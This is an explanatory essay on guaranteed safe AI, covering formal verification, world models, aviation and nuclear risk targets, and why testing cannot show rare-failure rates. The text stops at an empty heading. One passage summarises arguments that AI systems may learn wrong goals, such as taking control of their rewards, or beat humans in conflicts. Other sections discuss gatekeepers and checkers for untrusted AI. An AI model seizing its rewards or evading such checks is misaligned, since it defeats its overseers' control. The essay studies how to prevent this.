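# Guaranteed safe AI: the case for formal safety guarantees in autonomous, general-purpose and safety-critical systems

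## What is guaranteed safe AI?

Guaranteed safe AI (GS AI) is a family of proposals under which developers would release an AI system only with a quantitative safety guarantee. This guarantee is a figure for how likely the system is to break a stated safety requirement, backed by mathematics that other people can check. Most AI developers instead test a system, try to provoke failures, correct the ones they find, and release it once the results look good enough. The term GS AI dates from 2024, though several of the proposals are older.

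Suppose a neural network keeps a pendulum balanced upright despite random disturbances. Its maker might release it after 10,000 simulated runs from various starting positions in which the pendulum never fell. Or the maker might release the same network after a computer has checked a proof that, from every permitted starting position, the chance of a fall stays below a stated figure. Unlike the tests, the proof covers infinitely many starting positions that nobody tried, provided that its equations describe the real pendulum well enough.

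Proofs of this kind exist for small systems. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2024), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, took a neural-network controller for a pendulum and trained another network, V, to give every state of the pendulum (its angle and its speed of rotation) a nonnegative number. The number should be low near the upright position and high in the regions marked as unsafe. A program then checked some conditions on V across the whole range of states:

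- V is at most α at every permitted start.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- Until the pendulum reaches its target region, V falls on average as time passes.

If these hold, a theorem in the paper gives a probability of at least 1 − α/β that the pendulum reaches the target without first entering an unsafe region. With α = 1 and β = 10, the chance of entering an unsafe region first is at most one in ten. A nonnegative quantity that starts at 1 and decreases on average cannot reach 10 in more than a tenth of cases, because those cases alone would bring its average above 1. Two more thresholds give a similar bound on the chance that the pendulum then stays where it should.

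To check the conditions everywhere, the program divided the space of states into boxes and calculated limits on V and its average rate of change within each box. Where the limits were too loose to show whether the conditions held, it split the box and tried again. Each check took about 15 seconds on average, and training needed about three checks to produce a certificate that passed. This is a toy problem with two variables. Work in this area continues with *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which aims to learn the controller and its certificate together, so that the pair meets a success probability chosen in advance.

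### The world model, the specification and the verifier

The pendulum proof has the parts that are central to the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the paper that named this family of approaches.

The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. For the pendulum, it is an equation of motion with a random term. Without a world model, a proof can only relate inputs to outputs. It might establish that the controller never commands more than a certain force, but not that the pendulum stays up, because that depends on physics. Some of the uncertainty in a world model is expressed as ordinary probabilities. The rest may be Knightian uncertainty, to which nobody can assign a single probability. For this, the model allows a whole set of possibilities, and the guarantee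 has to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way, since an accurate and readable model of a person is probably out of reach.

The **safety specification** is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, often with a maximum probability of violation. It defines "safe" in a form that a program can use in calculations. Regulators and other outsiders can also dispute its exact terms, which Dalrymple and colleagues count among the main benefits of the approach.

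The **verifier** is the procedure that establishes how far the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the pendulum case, the verifier consists of the box-splitting program and the theorem that turns the checked conditions into a probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch eight applications, and three of them appear below beside the pendulum.

| System | World model | Safety specification |
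|---|---|---|
| Pendulum controller | Equation of motion with a random disturbance | Reach and stay near upright, avoiding unsafe states, with stated probabilities |
| AI that translates programs from one language to another | Permitted inputs, and what an attacker can and cannot do | The new program does what the old one did and lacks listed kinds of security flaw |
| Self-driving car | Other vehicles, people, weather and road layout, partly learned from data | A ranked set of driving rules, with a smaller core that holds outside the planned conditions |
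| Screening of DNA synthesis | How molecular structure relates to disease | Reject sequences usable for pathogens or toxins, accept beneficial ones |

The pendulum's world model can be written in one line, but the one for DNA screening would have to include a lot of biology, some of it not yet known. Researchers have managed simple cases of the program translation. The most ambitious of the eight sketches, a system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate, is very far from anything built so far.

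In paraphrase, the paper's Definition 3.1 runs as follows. A GS AI system is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, produced by one or more world models, one or more safety specifications and a verifier. It must meet these criteria:

1. The specification expresses how much risk society accepts, ideally settled by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
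3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much.

The last criterion is demanding. The model must allow every behaviour that can really occur, even if it also allows some that cannot, so that a proof covering everything the model allows also covers whatever does occur.

An appendix states the definition in symbols. It uses a policy π (the AI system, treated as a rule for choosing actions based on its past observations and actions), a world model m, a specification ψ and a verifier V. The specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result, V(π, m), falls in a permitted range. The value depends on the world model as well as the policy, so a guarantee has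 no definite meaning unless its world model is stated.

The definition does not restrict how developers build the AI system or require anyone to understand its inner workings. The verifier may examine the whole system before release. It may also examine outputs one at a time as part of a gatekeeper, a verified component that lets an output take effect only if it passes the safety check. A large, opaque model could then propose actions, and the guarantee would apply to those the gatekeeper allows.

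### Three forms of guarantee

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs, relative to the world model. For example, people can hope to prove that no one can log in to a machine without valid credentials, at least for the software.

When chance is involved, the guarantee may be a sound upper bound on the probability of violation, meaning that the true probability within the world model never exceeds the bound. The pendulum result is an example, because a lower bound on the probability of success gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound may be loose, and the proof alone isn't enough to tell whether it is. A system with a proved failure probability of at most 10% may fail far less often.

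The weakest form, by a wide margin, is an estimate of such a bound that converges on the right answer as the verifier gets more computing time. Dalrymple and colleagues offer it for cases where nobody can find a proof or define the unwanted behaviour formally. After any finite run the estimate may still be wrong, and convergence alone doesn't show by how much. In the paper's grading of verifiers, only methods that at least measure how much remains unchecked when the run stops count as giving strong guarantees.

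Actual analyses do not always fit neatly into these forms. Boeing has developed an experimental system that steers aircraft along the ground, using a neural network to judge the plane's position from camera images. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions that made the system fail. They found some in which the plane strayed far from the centre line or left the runway, and they eliminated several of the failure cases by retraining the network. This was a clever form of testing, and it produced a list of failures and a better network but no estimate of how many failures remained undiscovered.

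Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated such a figure in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. They ran Boeing's network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it misjudged the plane's position or heading. When the plane was pointing straight ahead, the network recognised this in 67.5% of images. They then built a simplified model of the plane and its controller, with these error rates in place of the camera and the network. A model checker, a program that works through all the states the model can reach, computed the probability that the plane would move more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

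The calculation covers every path through the model, but the model's error rates are estimated from a sample. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also computed confidence intervals, which they could do within a two-hour limit only for a horizon of four time steps. The results hold only if images in service come from the same distribution as the 11,108 images in the sample. Weather or lighting missing from the sample is also missing from the model, so whether this counts as GS AI depends on how strictly one reads the third criterion. Developers and regulators can still examine the resulting number and the assumptions behind it.

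### Formal verification and proof checking

GS AI builds on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a specified property in every case the model allows. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes the usual procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and outputs yes or no. If the output is no, the verifier typically supplies a counterexample, which is a sequence of events in which the system violates the property. If the output is yes, some tools also supply a proof. Chip designers routinely use such methods. GS AI uses the same procedure but allows the output to be a probability where necessary.

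The practice is much less mature for AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods cannot provide strong assurance about how frontier systems behave.

A machine-checkable proof is a string of symbols in which each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding one is hard because the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are 10^100 strings a hundred symbols long. Checking a string is easy because a program can read through it once and confirm each step. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, point to a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines long and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. They also note that splitting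 a problem into parts greatly shortens the search. A proof that takes 40 yes-or-no choices has about a trillion possible combinations, but if it splits into two independent halves of 20 choices each, there are only about two million to try in total.

This asymmetry makes it reasonable to accept a proof from an untrusted source. A proof certificate is a record of a proof that a small, trusted program can check. The producer may be a powerful AI system with unknown aims, but if its proof has a gap, the checker rejects it, and people need to understand only the checker. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, AI may write the code and the proof but never the proof-checker. The pendulum work divides the labour in the same way on a small scale. Training V on sampled points guarantees nothing, so the result counts only if it passes the later check over all the boxes. But a checker confirms only that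 the stated theorem follows from the stated assumptions. People still have to judge whether the specification and the world model were the right ones.

### Where the proposal comes from

Dalrymple and colleagues claim no novelty for the three-part design, which they trace back as far as the General Problem Solver, an AI program of 1961. Seshia and colleagues put out the first version of their paper in July 2016, after a workshop on safety and control for AI. They defined "Verified AI" as the goal of AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against mathematical requirements, and they listed five obstacles:

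- modelling the environment
- writing the specification
- modelling systems that learn
- building fast enough tools for training, testing and verification
- designing systems to be correct from the start

The first two are the problems of the world model and the safety specification under earlier names.

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro went further, proposing that powerful AI should run only as proof-carrying code, meaning software that comes with a proof that it meets its specification, on hardware built to run nothing else. They did not expect the deployed code to consist of neural networks, which they thought were too messy inside to verify. They argued that provable safety was the only way to control AI more capable than people.

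Other researchers, including David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), had similar agendas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had an agenda for "provably beneficial" AI. Some related work treats the AI and a human as partners in a game whose goal only the human knows, so the AI does best by attending to human feedback. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposed training networks to estimate a probability distribution over whole theories of the world, which could serve as a world model that makes its uncertainty explicit.

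At the AI summit at Bletchley in the UK, these three and Tegmark discovered how much their plans had in common. According to the 2024 paper, that meeting was a key reason it was written. A workshop in Berkeley followed in April 2024. *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* (2024), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the participants as having "independently converged" on the approach. Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors released the paper in May 2024.

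This position paper reports no experiments. It defines the family of approaches, grades possible versions of each component by strength, sketches applications and argues for more research. The demonstrations it can draw on come from other work, mostly on systems far smaller than a modern language model.

The case for guaranteed safe AI rests on two claims. The first is that AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general or used in safety-critical settings need formal safety guarantees, because tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in them. The second is that the guarantees are worth the effort, because researchers can plausibly produce them and the resulting systems can stay competitive with ones that lack them. It is possible to accept either claim and reject the other. For example, someone might agree that an autonomous system in charge of a power grid needs a proof, but doubt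 that anyone will produce one with reasonable effort and expense. They would then have to choose between doing without the system and running it with weaker assurance.

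## Why do autonomy, generality and high stakes call for stronger guarantees?

The case for holding some AI systems to a higher standard starts from industries that already manage serious dangers. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices go through exceptionally strict safety certification, and they think it plausible that AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical. Set out as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

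1. The more harm a failure can do, the lower the chance of failure that society should accept.
2. Some AI systems can do as much harm as a plane crash or a reactor accident, or soon will be able to.
3. Autonomy removes the person who might have stopped a bad action, and it multiplies the actions that nobody reviews.
4. Generality removes the fixed operating conditions on which ordinary certification relies.
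5. Industries with comparable stakes make developers demonstrate safety before anyone uses the product.
6. So such AI systems should meet a standard at least as strict, and their developers should have to show that they meet it.

This conclusion is about strong assurance in general, not proofs in particular. The case for formal guarantees needs a further premise, which must be defended separately.

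### Severity and tolerable risk

In aviation, the tolerable risk of a failure falls as its severity rises. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts failures into classes by severity and gives each class a numerical limit. The limits below come from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA's guidance for makers of large passenger aircraft.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Tolerable probability per flight hour |
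|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure comes from rough estimates that British regulators made in the 1960s while working on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of these, so they wanted system-caused accidents to happen less than once in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred types of catastrophic system failure and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave a limit of one per billion flight hours for each.

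The limit therefore applies to each type of failure separately, not to the aircraft as a whole. Meeting it is not enough, because as a rule no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it is. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

A societal risk curve is finer than a scale of four classes. It gives the highest yearly frequency that society will accept for accidents of each size. For example, a regulator might accept one accident that kills at least 10 people every 1,000 years, and one that kills at least 1,000 people every 100,000 years. Here the accepted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. A society that especially dreads large disasters could choose a steeper curve. Dalrymple and colleagues see this as a reason to want numbers from developers, since a regulator can compare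 them with a stated limit.

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) suggested illustrative risk limits for advanced AI: 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock that society has not prepared for. The table that lists them gives no time period, which matters because a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year permits about ten times as much risk over a decade as the same limit for the whole decade. Regulators would also struggle to calibrate the figures, because there is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to the accident statistics the British started from.

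### What autonomy adds

Suppose an AI system takes a million actions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of serious failure. The chance of at least one serious failure that day is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If the chance per action is one in a billion, the daily chance drops to about 0.1%.

A 0.1% daily chance of at least one failure becomes about 31% over a year. To keep the yearly chance below one in a thousand, the system would need a failure rate of roughly three per trillion actions.

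If human reviewers caught 99 of every 100 failures, the rate of undetected failures would fall from one in a million to one in a hundred million, and the daily chance of a failure getting through would fall from 63% to about 1%. But few organisations could afford the staff to check a million actions a day. At ten seconds per action, it would take about 350 people working eight-hour shifts without a break.

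Aircraft certification depends on people in a similar way. A manufacturer's safety analysis may count on the crew to deal with a failure if they get a recognisable warning and the response takes no exceptional skill or strength. The analysis for a system that runs without a crew can't count on this, so its designers have to provide the same protection by other means.

Autonomy therefore calls for a much lower failure rate per action, or for an automatic replacement for the reviewer, such as a gatekeeper. It also calls for a plan for when something goes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so a critical system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop.

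Copies of one model share the same flaws, so their failures may well not be independent. In an extreme case, all of a day's million actions might fail together on one day in a million, and none on any other day. The average failure rate per action would still be one in a million, and the chance of any failure on a given day would be tiny. But a million failures at once could overwhelm safeguards that cope well with one.

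An attacker who finds an input that causes a failure can use it repeatedly, which also breaks the assumption. In long tasks, an early mistake can make later mistakes more likely, though a later step sometimes repairs it.

Independence matters just as much for backups. If two detectors each miss one danger in a thousand, and their misses are independent, only one danger in a million gets past both. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this calculation for a group of models that screen for malicious inputs. The FAA warns that such independence may not exist in practice and calls for specific studies to establish it. It would probably be hard to establish for two models trained on much the same data.

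Anyone who wants AI to be as safe as aircraft also has to choose a unit for measuring failure rates. Aviation uses flight hours. If the limit of one in a billion applies to each hour of operation, a system that runs continuously has about a one in 100,000 chance of failing each year. If the limit applies to each of a million daily actions, the yearly chance is the 31% above. "At least as strict" could mean either, and the yearly chances differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

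### What generality adds

Ordinary certification covers a stated set of conditions. An aircraft's equipment has to work throughout the operating envelope in its flight manual, including any changes that emergency procedures make to that envelope. It also has to withstand turbulence, lightning and other conditions that the aircraft will probably meet, up to a severity that certification standards and precedent set in advance. Engineers can list each system's functions, work out what happens if each function fails, and classify each failure.

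A general-purpose system has no such list. Its developer doesn't know which jobs people will give it, and the same error might be harmless in one job and fatal in another. There is no obvious way to repeat the Concorde calculation and divide a total allowance among a hundred types of failure, because nobody knows what the types are. Conditions also change once the system is in use. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume that distribution shift will occur, partly because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

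The specification also becomes harder to write. Engineers routinely specify that a controller must keep a robot from hitting things, but it is much less clear how to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a robust specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead prohibit advice the chatbot "believes" is harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

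They could also choose something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. That measure would be subject to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The better a system is at planning, the more accurate the specification has to be, because the system may find ways to satisfy the measure without avoiding the harm.

Generality makes a guarantee both more necessary and harder to obtain. The usual substitute, testing the system in the conditions it will meet, loses much of its value when nobody can list those conditions. But the world model and the specification that a guarantee needs would also have been based on that list.

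The FAA faces a small version of the same difficulty with emergency exits and emergency lighting. It exempts them from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the relevant probabilities, and instead requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability. A strict regulator could do without a meaningful number here partly because engineers understand exits and lights well, which is not true of large neural networks.

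One way to ease the tension is to guarantee less. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The guarantee would apply to orders from any AI system, however general. They also point out that engineers can sometimes define safety for a whole vehicle even when they cannot define correct behaviour for the part that recognises objects. It is much harder to say whether a similar approach can cover a general-purpose system across all its uses.

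### Why a system without a dangerous job might still be dangerous

Autonomy and generality call for stronger guarantees only if they can lead to serious harm. A program that sorts holiday photographs can be completely autonomous without needing any proof. When a system works in a power station or an operating theatre, the potential harm is obvious. Proponents need another reason to expect harm from a general-purpose assistant with no dangerous job, and Dalrymple and colleagues summarise three from the wider literature.

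To get an AI system to solve a complex problem in an open-ended setting, developers have to define formally what counts as solving it. This is hard to do without leaving a substantial gap between what they specify and what they mean. Researchers have observed this gap in existing systems and studied it in theory.

When interests conflict, the more intelligent side tends to win, as a grandmaster beats a novice at chess. Humans dominate other species mainly because they are better at making and carrying out complex plans. If AI systems become substantially more intelligent than people and have aims that conflict with human interests, people should expect to lose.

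A system may **learn the wrong goal** even if developers specify the intended one correctly. For example, if people train a system by rewarding good behaviour, it might get the most reward by taking control of the rewards instead of doing what they want. The paper cites both experiments and theory on this problem also.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. Specification gaps and wrongly learned goals have turned up in real systems, though that alone doesn't show how much damage they would do in more capable ones. The claim about intelligence relies mostly on an analogy with chess. Chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI system starts with whatever access its operators give it, and intelligence may count for less when the other side holds most of the resources. The concern is greater for a system that already has a lot of autonomy and can use it to gain more access.

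Incomplete specifications are also a problem for GS AI, because its proofs cover only what the specification includes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety share this problem, since they also have to formalise what the system should do. That seems fair, but it makes incomplete specifications a better reason to be cautious about powerful AI than to choose proofs over other methods.

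Someone who finds all of this too speculative can still accept the argument for stronger guarantees when AI is used in aircraft, hospitals and power grids, though it then covers far fewer systems.

### What comparable industries require

According to Wasil and colleagues, mature high-risk industries put the burden of proof on the developer. Under the "affirmative safety" they propose for AI, regulators would choose the categories of risk and set an acceptable level for each, and developers would have to show that their activities keep the risk below that level. Developers then could not release a system when nobody knows how dangerous it is, whereas they could if regulators had to prove the danger.

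An absence of accidents doesn't prove that a system is safe either. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, whose earlier flights had shown unexpected erosion. Feynman argued that the erosion was a warning, and that the lack of a catastrophe so far didn't guarantee that the next flight would be safe.

Nuclear power has explicit safety targets. In the US, a reactor design must be expected to suffer core damage less than once in 10,000 years. A hundred reactors that only just met this target would still have core damage about once a century between them, just as small risks add up over many autonomous actions. Another US target limits the risk of death from reactor accidents to 0.1% of certain other risks that the population faces.

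These industries demand strong evidence from developers, but it is not mainly formal proof. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the standards body RTCA issued in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises it as an acceptable way to get software approved, though not the only one. DO-178C sets objectives for planning, writing and verifying software, and describes activities for meeting them and the evidence a company should keep. Software must meet a more demanding level if its failure would be more serious.

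DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, applies only to developers "wishing to use formal methods" (Cofer and Miller, 2014). Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Certification Case Studies* works through three examples in which different kinds of formal method satisfied DO-178C objectives. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* says the supplement has greatly improved the prospects for formal evidence in certification, but that companies and regulators will probably need more guidance before they can adopt it.

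In Europe, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) also lets companies use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it. A proof could qualify, but neither regulator requires one.

The FAA accepts that nobody can test a complex, integrated system exhaustively, because the number of tests is too large or because nobody can determine all the states the system might be in. It therefore uses "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The process becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases. The one-in-a-billion limit is for hazards that engineers can control statistically, so not every piece of flight software has been measured or proved to meet it.

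Experience in service counts too. A manufacturer that wants to reuse old software must examine the software's history in earlier aircraft and deal with any safety problems. The FAA has kept the numerical limits from the Concorde era because it judges that safety in service has been acceptable with those limits and fail-safe design.

### The bridge figures

Dalrymple and colleagues also use bridges to show the value of theory. They write that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade (citing McCullough, 2001), and that a deeper understanding of civil engineering later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade (citing Cook, 2014).

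The modern figure looks plausible. *Identifying Characteristics of Bridges Vulnerable to Hydraulic Hazards Using Bridge Failure Data* (Wirkijowski and Moon, 2020) reports a related 2015 study by Cook and colleagues, which estimated that 1.52 in 10,000 bridges collapse each year from flooding, erosion and similar causes, or about 0.15% per decade. These causes account for more than half of the recorded failures, so the total rate should be below about 0.3% per decade. The true rate is probably higher, because the database relies on voluntary reports and misses some collapses.

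The 25% figure is second-hand and deserves more caution. Even if it is right, the two figures measure different things, because one covers new bridges in their first years and the other covers bridges of all ages.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from theory. According to Wirkijowski and Moon, the 2015 study found that changes in design specifications and maintenance rules had not significantly reduced failure rates, and that no construction era was more prone to failure than the others. These findings weaken the simple account in which better theory led to safer bridges, though they don't refute the historical claim, because the study did not compare modern bridges with those of the 1870s.

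Wirkijowski and Moon examined 125 bridges in three states that had failed because of water. Inspectors had put about a quarter of them in the safest category for scour, which is erosion around the foundations. Either the floods were worse than the assessments allowed for, or the assessments underestimated the danger. GS AI would face a similar risk if a proof relied on a world model that was too optimistic about the system's surroundings.

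### From strong assurance to formal guarantees

The comparison with other industries supports strict standards and placing the burden of proof on developers, but it gives much less support to the claim that the evidence must be formal. A developer could accept every premise in the argument and offer process rules, tests, monitoring and backups instead, as aircraft manufacturers do.

Wasil and colleagues allow for this. They would let regulators consider evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, and about the developer's security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies. They include formal proofs as one kind of evidence.

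Dalrymple and colleagues say a safety case could use empirical arguments, theoretical ones or both. They also acknowledge that GS AI may not be the only route to a quantitative guarantee. Researchers might extract a readable set of rules from a neural network and prove things about those rules without a separate world model. They suspect this could be harder, since the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

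Proponents can answer that aviation's approach doesn't transfer to AI. In development assurance, engineers specify what each part should do and verify that the design does it. Nobody specifies the parts of a neural network this way, so such a process has much less to check. Aviation also has decades of service experience with designs that change slowly, while AI developers replace their models frequently, and each new model may have abilities the last one lacked.

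These are good reasons to doubt that aviation's methods would be enough for highly capable AI. They don't show that proofs would succeed where those methods fail, and a regulator unsatisfied with both could refuse permission. Proponents still have to show that no practical combination of weaker methods can justify the confidence that the stakes require. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such combinations to fall short for systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or have even low-level autonomous capabilities. Their main reason is that any empirical evaluation has to assume that the test conditions are similar enough to the conditions of use.

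## Can testing supply enough assurance?

Even if test conditions matched the conditions of use perfectly, tests could support only limited claims about rare failures. The same arithmetic sets this limit for aircraft software, cars and language models.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that such a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, set this chance to 5%:

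(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials with no failures. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials. The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what was known before the test, so it may not be 95%.

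Demonstrating that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight hour, would therefore take three billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years of continuous operation for one machine, or 34 years for 10,000 copies. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the same claim would then need about 4.7 billion hours.

Fixing a fault doesn't restore the earlier record, because the repaired system is a different one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix other than running the software for a long time again.

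Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without the test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. This needs correcting, because the evidence supports the claim with only 63% confidence. A car with a failure rate of exactly one in a million miles would still have a 37% chance of a clean run. At 95% confidence, a million clean miles shows only that the rate is below three per million miles. Showing that it is below one per million with the same confidence would take three million clean miles.

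### The classic results

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testers would expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. The calculation assumes testing under actual operating conditions and a constant chance of failure per input. If that chance varied over time, testers would need even more data.

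Fixing bugs as testing reveals them helps less than one might hope, because the bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli took data on six programs whose failure rates fell as bugs were removed, and extrapolated the trend to their target reliability. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

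Littlewood and Strigini also asked what someone with no prior knowledge should expect of a system after a test with no failures. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant average rate and that the test represents real use. In their model, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting as long again. After a thousand hours without failure, it therefore has a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, and there is very little reason to expect it to survive a million.

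*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, is the usual reference for cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars driving constantly at 25 miles per hour about 12.5 years. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the same fleet would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving.

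A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the 275 million miles in under seven weeks. But if the cars drive on public roads, people are exposed to the risk before much of the evidence has been collected. Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could demonstrate before selling cars to the public.

Testing works much better when the reliability target is modest. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million clean miles could show acceptable rates of injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline that rules out assuming safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would support that figure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest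 level, while recognising how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

One exception that may matter for AI is that a computer can often run trials faster than they occur in use, and assurance depends on the number of trials. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could reach their very strict target in about 1.3 years. If the system handles ten inputs a second, testing would again take over a million years.

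This exception might help an AI system that gives one important recommendation a day. It would help much less with the system in the previous section that takes a million actions a day, because demonstrating its target of about three failures per trillion actions would take about a trillion trials without a failure. A developer with enough computers might run that many, but would also need an automatic judge that doesn't systematically overlook any kind of failure.

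### What prior knowledge can save

The rule of three uses only the test results, but engineers usually know more than that. Suppose they are 90% sure that a simple device has no serious fault, and they know that the only fault it could have would make it fail about once in 10,000 hours. If the device then runs for 100,000 hours without failing, the chance that it has the fault drops from 10% to about one in 200,000. The expected failure rate is then about 0.5 failures per billion hours. A hundred copies could complete this test in six weeks, whereas the rule of three would require 342,000 machine-years of testing.

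The saving depends on the claim that no other faults are possible. If the fault could instead cause a failure once in 10 million hours, a device with it would pass the test 99% of the time. After a pass, the engineers would still see an almost 10% chance that the device had the fault, and the expected failure rate would be about ten times too high.

In a less favourable example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone wants to be 50% confident that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. In one version of the calculation, they must be 45.8% confident before testing begins. A thousand hours of testing without a failure then raises their confidence to 50%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from the prior belief, which therefore needs its own evidence.

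That evidence might come from a well-tested theory, a simple design, or small changes to a product with a long record. A development method's past success is also evidence, though weaker than its users may think. If the method has worked in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it works next time as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next product falls short.

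These sources of confidence are weaker for large neural networks. There is no settled theory for predicting their failures, and a new model may differ from the old one in ways nobody knows how to measure. Littlewood and Strigini complained that ordinary software also lacked a convincing measure of how similar two products were. A long safety record for one model is some evidence about its successor, but it is hard to say how much.

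### When conditions change

The calculations so far depend on the tests being a fair sample of actual use. Suppose an AI system always fails in a certain situation, and the situation makes up one in 10 million test cases. The system has about a 90% chance of passing a million tests, after which the rule of three gives a bound of three failures per million. If the situation makes up one in a thousand cases in actual use, the system will fail a thousand times per million, more than 300 times the bound.

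More tests of the same kind don't solve distribution shift, where a system faces conditions that differ from those in its tests. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody could use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. Sometimes the system changes the environment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that people may drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they get used to them, which would undermine results from earlier road tests.

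Developers can respond by testing a wider range of conditions, monitoring the system in use and withdrawing it when conditions drift too far from those tested. These measures work best when failures are survivable and give some warning, and don't help much if the first sign of a new situation is a catastrophe.

### Adversaries who search for failures

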